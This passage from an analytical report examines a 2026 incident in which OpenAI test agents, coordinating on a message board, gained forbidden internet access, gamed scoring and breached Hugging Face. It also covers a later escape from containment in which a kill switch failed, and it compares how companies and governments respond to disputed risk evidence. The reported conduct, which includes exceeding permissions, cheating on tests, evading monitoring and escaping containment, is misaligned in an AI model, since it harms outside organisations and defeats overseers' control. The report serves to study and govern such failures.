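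The outside investigation was also limited in scope and independence. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and looked almost entirely at events from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what the report notes. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that wanting companies to remain willing to invite investigators affected some of their drafting decisions. To read the enormous transcripts, they had to rely on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the attack. Cotra told Axios that the investigators did not think this agent had deceived them, but they could not confirm this.

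Part of the argument was about the word "rogue". Woodward rejected it because the agents had a task and tried to complete it by cheating. Hobbhahn accepted it as a description of behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but did not mean that the model had developed malicious goals. The transcripts support this narrower use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes some agents that described the attack as probably unauthorised but continued, and others that refused to take part. There is less evidence of a plot against people. Greenblatt (2026) summarises the investigation and reports that agents tried to fool the automated scoring system but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

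OpenAI's admissions partly settled the question of blame. The company attributed the break-in to a systemic failure of both alignment and security, as Otto reports in *OpenAI* (2026), and wrote that it "should never have occurred". After that, nobody had to prove that the precautions were inadequate. Legal responsibility was a separate matter. Senator Josh Hawley asked Altman who is liable "when AI goes rogue", which cannot be determined from a transcript.

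### Why the forecasts stayed open

Both sides could find support for their forecasts in OpenAI's report. The company repeated the hacking test with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT, and found that the model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. It also calculated that its current monitoring system, which it had not run on these tests in July, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. These results suggest that ordinary precautions would have made a large difference.

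However, they come from OpenAI, and the METR and Redwood investigation did not cover how well safeguards worked. OpenAI had also expanded its monitoring since July, so the calculation may overstate what it could have caught then. And a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when a company runs tens of thousands of agents. If the reduction applied evenly to the 700 attackers, seven would remain, and it took only one agent to start the main message board that the others joined.

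The safety researchers' case rests more on how the behaviour arose. OpenAI found that attempts to get round restrictions and to communicate without permission became more common during a training run that helped produce the internal model. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour. Better isolation would not remove these habits, and a stronger model might use them more effectively.

Even this evidence suggests some ordinary fixes. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents were given impossible tasks by mistake, so better test design could remove one reason to cheat, however capable the models become.

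The escape on 20 September was an early test of the new safeguards, with mixed results. According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in a Beijing business newspaper, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. In July the company had taken more than a week to notice. But the agent had still escaped, despite tighter controls and training that already penalised such behaviour. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* adds that a kill switch failed. The security reading predicts the much faster detection, and the safety reading predicts the continued attempts.

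A more useful test would run successive models on the same tasks under the same safeguards and count their attempts to break out. The rate should stay low as the models improve if precautions are the main problem, and rise if the safety researchers are right. The result would still need careful interpretation, because some models can recognise a test.

### Actions that did not have to wait

A laboratory did not need to decide which forecasts were right before doing most of what either side recommended. The table compares the main proposals, with reasons inferred from the two positions.

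| Action | Value if poor precautions were the main cause | Value if future models will be harder to stop | Depends on who is right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the affected tests and isolate them better | Closes the gap | Limits harm while researchers study the cause | No |
| Monitor every such test as it runs | Catches break-ins early | Also shows whether the behaviour is spreading | No |
| Search old records and warn affected organisations | Lets them repair the damage | Also reveals how long the behaviour has existed | No |
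| Remove impossible tasks and reward agents for stopping | Adds cheap protection | Removes a motive to cheat | No |
| Give outside investigators access | Shows which precautions failed | Shows why the agents acted as they did | No |
| Pause training for many months | Adds little once repairs are finished | Gives time to find better methods | Yes |
| Put alignment research ahead of control | Neglects the quicker remedy | Addresses the cause | Yes |

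Experts from both communities had asked for several of these steps within days. Stephen Casper of Harvard thought monitoring an agent's whole sequence of actions should be standard. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network supported stronger containment but warned that even the best practices might not be enough. Saxe wanted OpenAI to share more details with other scientists. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies keep systematic records of incidents and investigate the underlying causes of the worst ones.

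When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, commercial AI models refused to process the malicious commands because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company used an open model on its own computers instead, and it advises others to have one ready before an incident. This preparation is sensible whether the next attacker is an escaped agent or a criminal.

All of these measures use resources. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring increases the computing power needed for the work it covers by about 20 per cent. That is a large increase, but the company can reduce it later if the monitoring finds nothing.

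Both readings also justify a short pause in training, because repairs take time, but they differ over when it should end. On the security reading, training can resume once the company has fixed its test environments and switched on its monitors. On the safety reading, those repairs may hold only until the next large improvement in the models, so training should wait for evidence that the models no longer try to get out, and nobody knows how long that would take.

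A middle course is to prepare for a long pause without starting one. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, published a letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to deliberately slow AI development. Governments could fund that work while the forecasts are still disputed, and would then have the option of a coordinated pause if the evidence became more worrying.

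### What OpenAI did at each step

The most damaging delay came before the public argument began. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. On 5 July, after the agents' activity caused an outage, the company opened a security incident. The leaders responsible did not know about the message board or understand its importance, so they repaired the affected service and let the tests resume. By 8 July the agents had set up a new board. This was a failure to pass on information, the first of the report's four sources of disagreement, but there is no sign that anyone had heard two expert opinions and could not choose between them.

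OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what was happening. It began stopping the tests on 19 July in response to a security alert that day, and connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July. The public dispute over the agents' motives came later, so it cannot have delayed these steps.

The incident's influence on the first training pause is harder to judge. OpenAI halted reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August. The company cited both the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. It reached that conclusion about Astra on 7 August, ten days after Altman had spoken of a pause, so the incident was probably the original cause and Astra was a reason to keep some restrictions.

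The conditions for resuming drew on both readings. OpenAI required better isolation and monitoring, as security experts had recommended, and wanted more evidence of alignment before starting its largest run. It had consulted the security company CrowdStrike as well as METR and Redwood, and its report used some of the latter's findings. The disagreement may have shaped this broader response, but the response would fit equally well if OpenAI had found both kinds of failure in its own records. OpenAI's public statements do not describe an internal debate that would show which explanation is right.

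OpenAI also adopted a rule that if responders cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm, they should pause the activity. Experts can then debate what the agent was doing while it is stopped. This is a good use of a temporary restriction, provided the shutdown works.

The second pause followed new events rather than a change in the balance of opinion. News reports linked it to the incidents on government websites, while OpenAI linked it to the escape on 20 September. The company decided not to restart the training run involved and planned a new one with more alignment work. Executives may also have had commercial and political reasons for caution, since OpenAI was preparing to go public and in July had been seeking government approval to release its most powerful model.

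Events seem to have influenced Anthropic too. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August Anthropic held that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Less than three weeks later, it paused some training after its own agents had hacked outside systems, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). The timing suggests, but does not prove, that finding incidents in its own records influenced Anthropic more than the argument about those at OpenAI.

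### What governments did

In the US government's first reported response, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, Courtney Rozen of Reuters wrote on 23 July. Six weeks earlier, the government had suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models because of a reported jailbreak. The severity of the harm alone does not explain why the government intervened more forcefully in June. The cases also differed in that Anthropic's models were in public use, while OpenAI had already stopped its tests.

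The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House had not published it by 10 September, so outsiders could not see whether the break-in had affected it.

That week Hawley opened a Senate investigation and asked OpenAI for internal messages and the reasons for its decisions by 1 October. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, reports that the senator called the company's leadership reckless and cited recent warnings from AI researchers. One of those researchers, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. His forecast helped to justify the inquiry, but Hawley's questions about what OpenAI knew and did are worth answering even if the forecast is far too high.

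In late September Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers, but said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China. That argument is about competition and does not depend on whether the security or the safety experts were right. The public record shows officials citing experts who supported their positions, but not that any government postponed a decision because the two communities disagreed, or sided with one after comparing their evidence.

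Booth reports that laws in California and New York require large AI companies to disclose safety incidents only if they risk causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI therefore did not have to disclose the break-in. A lower threshold would be useful under either reading, because outsiders need the same facts to judge a company's precautions and its models' behaviour. But Willison points out that OpenAI had either failed to find the RubyGems attack in its records or had found it and not told RubyGems. Requiring companies to report incidents would address only the second possibility, so the law would also need to require them to search their records.

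## Written rules for acting on disputed evidence

When experts disagree about a danger, neither side can usually prove its case before the deadline, so the outcome depends on which side bears the burden of proof. A divided panel leads to a release if a laboratory may release a model unless someone shows that it is dangerous, and to a restriction if the laboratory must first show that the model is safe. Company policies, laws and proposals for AI emergencies assign this burden differently, and a single document may assign it one way for filters and another way for a pause.

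### When nobody can rule out the danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes measures intended to make it harder to use the model for catastrophic harm and to prevent theft of its weights. They include filters on dangerous requests, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and limits on the data that can leave the company's network.

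According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, Opus 4 had not passed Anthropic's threshold, but the company could not rule out that the model might need the stricter protections. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, explained that Anthropic feared the model could help a novice terrorist make a far more destructive weapon than they could otherwise make, and wanted to "bias towards caution" while the evidence was unclear. Anthropic could return Opus 4 to the level below if later tests showed that it did not need such strict protections. The company released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, at that lower level.

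This standard follows from a change in October 2024, when the company stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began requiring its staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold. If they cannot make that case, the stricter safeguards apply. Disagreement among experts therefore counts in favour of both applying the safeguards and keeping them.

The standard is easiest to defend when the safeguards cost little. Being unable to rule out harm is a good reason to install a filter, but a much weaker reason to close a service that hospitals use. Suppose the laboratory with the six forecasts could install filters that cost 1 unit and prevent half of a loss of 100. The filters are worth having once the probability of harm exceeds 2 per cent. The mean, median and geometric mean of odds of the six forecasts are all far above that, so nobody has to settle which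 one to use. For the 30-day closure, the threshold was 15 per cent, and the decision depended on the choice of pooling rule.

It also becomes less informative as models improve, because people can rule out fewer dangers. In February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this was getting harder to establish and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. This was a sensible response to the dispute, because the company did some of the work that a crossed threshold would have required without first proving that the model had crossed it.

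Outsiders may also struggle to check a company's claim that it *has* ruled something out. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reports that in 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. When it released Opus 4, it said the model did not need ASL-4 protections, but its policy did not publicly define them. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

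In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI used almost the same words about its model Astra, reporting that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its safety framework. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI cited expert assessments as well as its own tests, but did not report how much the experts agreed.

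OpenAI's response was lighter than its own rules prescribed for a confirmed case. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to halt further development of a model that reaches the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. If a model only seems likely to cross a threshold, the company must start work on safeguards. In August OpenAI tightened its security controls, monitored every use of Astra as an agent, and paused only the internal work that did not yet meet the new controls. Eleven days later it was still rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

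On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that further tests had convinced the company that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. If OpenAI had waited for that conclusion before acting, people would have worked with the model under looser controls for another 25 days. One confirmed suspicion doesn't show that the standard is right in general, but here a reversible measure was in place while the evidence was unclear.

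### Who decides, and who gets a hearing

The documents also differ in whose opinion counts. The table compares Anthropic's policy of July 2026 with OpenAI's framework of April 2025.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the final decision? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy | Company leadership, after a recommendation from an internal Safety Advisory Group |
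| Who checks it? | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body | A committee of the board |
| Must the company hear outside experts? | Only in certain cases | No, but the advisory group may ask for independent opinions |
| What goes on record? | Internal comments go to the board and the trust, and outside reviewers publish their findings | The company documents the advisory group's decision and reasoning |

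Google DeepMind has a similar arrangement. Mengesha describes its alerts for "critical capability levels", which lead to stricter safety requirements. Under the February 2025 version of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework*, staff who receive such an alert assess the risk with internal and outside experts as needed, and company councils approve the response. At all three companies, insiders make the final decision and can often do so without consulting anyone outside.

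Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the most detailed rules on dissent. In any outside review, the reviewer must state any disagreement with the main claims in the company's risk report, give reasons, and judge whether the company has hidden anything important from the public. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff, and the trust must approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers may publish any concerns, apart from confidential details.

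But such a review is compulsory only if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed its threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. This reverses the burden of proof that applied to Opus 4. If the company's experts cannot agree that the model has crossed the threshold, its leaders might never conclude that it has, and the review would then not be required. The trust can limit this problem, because it has been able to request an outside review of any risk report since April 2026.

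The same reversal affects Anthropic's promise to delay a dangerous model. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable. In the 2026 version, Anthropic promises a delay in narrower circumstances. In one case, it must have, or be about to have, a highly capable model and "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. Experts often disagree about what competitors can do, and any serious doubt on that point releases Anthropic from the promise, though it can still choose to pause.

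Anthropic changed the policy because it feared that a careful company that paused alone would fall behind and let the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It therefore separated what it would do itself from what it recommended for the whole industry. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi was surprised that Anthropic would not aim to do at least what it thought everyone should have to do, and doubted that the new policy would make it do so. The worry about competitors is reasonable, but every competitor can make the same argument.

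OpenAI's framework has a better response to disagreement, which is to gather more evidence. If the first tests leave the answer unclear, the advisory group can order a "deep dive", which may include expert attacks on the model, laboratory studies or tests by outsiders. If the model hasn't been released, OpenAI can wait for the results. If people are already using it, someone must also decide whether they keep their access in the meantime.

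Recording the reasons for a decision is useful, but the record can leave out dissent. A note that explains why five people recommended a release may not mention that a sixth put the risk at 60 per cent. Attaching each person's estimate, and the evidence that would change it, would take little extra effort. Channels for reporting broken rules do not cover this kind of dissent, because an employee may think that colleagues followed every procedure and still misjudged the risk.

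These procedures are also slow. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months and asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days, so an emergency could easily be over before the review ends. A newer arrangement at OpenAI may be faster. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, introduces a pilot in which four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) assess OpenAI's models and safeguards from a secure environment on site. The pilot's protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Assessors who already have access and permission to read the records could give a second opinion within a day.

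### What governments require

Companies also have to fit their own rules to public ones. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework explaining how its practices match California's SB 53, a transparency law for advanced AI, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

Companies sign the EU code voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code requires them to define in advance which risks they would accept, allow a margin for uncertainty, and go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. They must usually involve independent evaluators. They must also report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, even if they only have reasonable grounds to suspect that their model caused it, so they cannot wait for experts to agree about what happened.

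SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and describe how far outside evaluators helped assess a new model. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert an authority if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law gives California no general power to block a model's release because experts are worried about it. A dispute among experts may therefore affect what the public learns without affecting whether the company releases the model.

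The US federal government has moved towards vetting models before release, which was the subject of a June 2026 executive order. But while the White House kept its voluntary testing framework unpublished, outsiders could not look up which results would count against a release or who would settle disputes about them.

The EU code is the clearest of these on who must show what before a release, although the developer chooses the criteria and makes the first judgement. Neither the code nor SB 53 contains a procedure for weighing the views of two qualified experts who disagree.

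### Triggers fixed in advance

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London research institute Chatham House, proposes that governments prepare crisis powers that take effect automatically when specific conditions occur. Officials could then demand data quickly, temporarily restrict how a system operates, and contact other governments through channels they had already set up. Courts would limit these powers, and strict transparency rules would help prevent misuse.

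The paper bases its case for preparation on earlier crises. Governments could extend the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer fairly quickly in 2016 because American officials had written a draft years before. Wilkinson and colleagues also argue that the response to the 2008 financial crisis succeeded because the harm affected the major powers alike, suitable institutions already existed, the nature of the problem was clear, and authority was concentrated. When experts disagree about an AI system, that clarity is missing. A trigger can partly replace it if people can recognise the trigger without settling the wider dispute.

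A rule for restricting an AI model works better if its trigger is an event that engineers can check in the logs, such as "An agent has reached a computer outside its test environment." A trigger such as "Experts conclude that the model is dangerous" would restart the experts' argument and reward anyone who can manufacture disagreement. A government could add that the restriction lasts 72 hours, that it ends sooner if a second team finds that the alarm was false, and that a named official must give written reasons for any extension.

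People with very different forecasts can accept such a rule. Suppose the restriction causes a loss of 15 units whenever it starts. Sceptics think there is a 5 per cent chance that an agent will escape this year, so they expect the rule to cause a loss of 0.75 units. Worried experts put the chance at 60 per cent and expect a loss of 9 units, but they also expect the rule to prevent more harm. Restricting the system now would cause a loss of 15 units whoever was right. The conditional rule is a simple example of a policy that works under several forecasts, but it fails if the harm comes before the trigger or without it.

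Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry to find such gaps. A public authority would keep a library of possible crises. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan for them. Each plan would state what would make the organisation act, what it would do and which resources it had set aside. The authority could then discover, for example, that a hospital network's plan relies on a cloud provider that intends to shut down in the same situation.

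The registry would also include cases that current company policies miss. In one of Mengesha's examples, a model copies itself out of a laboratory but fails to improve itself, which leaves everyone unsure how dangerous it is. Experts who had already discussed that case might still disagree, but they would have chosen their first response in advance.

Companies have reasons to resist publishing triggers, which limit their managers' freedom and may weaken their position in negotiations with regulators. Badly chosen triggers also do damage. Repeated false alarms destroy trust and create pressure to relax the rules, while triggers that are too hard to meet let harm accumulate unnoticed. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with benefits such as access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. Practice exercises would also help, because companies can only predict how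 an untried trigger will work.

### Reports that look for consensus

Governments also commission scientists to establish what experts agree on. The best-known example for AI is the International AI Safety Report. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, describes its first full edition, which 96 experts wrote with the backing of 30 countries. Its main purpose was to bring evidence together and identify existing agreement. The experts could also use work that was not peer-reviewed, and they chose sources partly for their openness about methods, limitations and opposing views.

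The report could set experts' conflicting positions side by side. The 2025 edition reported that some experts considered a loss of human control over AI implausible, some considered it likely, and some thought it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. This keeps the minority view visible, whichever that is, but doesn't show how many experts hold each view or why. Koehler's experiments suggest that readers may then imagine a more even split than there is.

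Bommasani wants scientists to try to form a consensus where none exists. He proposes doing this at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference that more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. The effort could begin with a permanent working group, a special category for papers, and debates, with researchers surveyed before and after the conference.

His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose authors seek agreement through discussion instead of voting. If they cannot agree, they express the uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical probabilities, and they may describe alternative interpretations. Reports also include comments from dissenting authors and reviewers. Governments edit the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto changes that misrepresent the science.

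Critics object that a search for consensus can hide warnings from a minority. Experts agree most easily on expected outcomes they can quantify, so a consensus text may play down extreme possibilities. In 2007, for instance, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. That range left out a possible rapid acceleration in ice sheet flow because scientists could not yet model it well. The IPCC disclosed the omission, but a reader who remembered only the numbers would have missed it. Bommasani accepts the general criticism and notes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks.

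A consensus process does not have to produce one opinion. Scientists who disagree about the size of a danger can still agree on how to measure it or how to reduce their uncertainty. For example, the 2025 safety report found broad agreement that people should judge the risks of openly available models by how much those models add to existing risks. This is a good answer to the claim that AI researchers are too divided to agree on anything. It only partly answers the worry about minority warnings, because a busy minister may read the summary and never reach the dissenting comments. The summary should therefore include the highest estimate of the danger that any expert can support with evidence.

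None of these processes could produce an answer during an emergency. The safety report took more than a hundred people many months, and the IPCC publishes a full assessment roughly every five years. Such processes could do more good beforehand, by settling which tests to trust. Bommasani gives two examples of suitable topics, how to choose evaluations of AI models and how to set the thresholds at which rules apply. Researchers still disagree, for instance, about whether the computing power used to train a model is a useful sign of its risk. If researchers had already agreed on a test for hacking ability, a laboratory could run it on the first day of a crisis and spend less time arguing about what the result meant.

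### What six weeks of delay buys

A company can also slow down without any trigger. On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic's July policy allowed for this, since the company had written that it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the policy did not cover.

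The AI Futures Project, a group that models the pace of AI development, published forecasts of the effect in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026). Its forecasters' median estimate was that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days, or 8 to 12 hours for each week of delay. A small effect is plausible because other companies are still training models and Anthropic's own research continues, but the estimate comes from a forecasting model, not a measurement.

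Six weeks of delay at one company achieves very little if the aim is to give banks, hospitals and governments more time before dangerous AI exists anywhere. It is more useful for protecting Anthropic's next model, because it gives the company's engineers up to six more weeks to work before training starts. That time matters most for protections that have to be ready on the first day, such as defences against the theft of weights. It matters much less for work that the engineers could do equally well while the model trains.

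The same distinction applies to a pause after an incident. Officials should ask what work someone will finish during the pause and whether that work requires one. A three-day test to decide whether to reopen a service can be more useful than a six-week pause with no specific task. A pause meant to postpone a danger that several companies could create has to cover most of them.

Amodei announced a smaller measure that may suit disputed evidence better. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. In that time, a prepared expert panel could give its estimates, testers could examine the question the panel disagreed on, and the panel could answer again.
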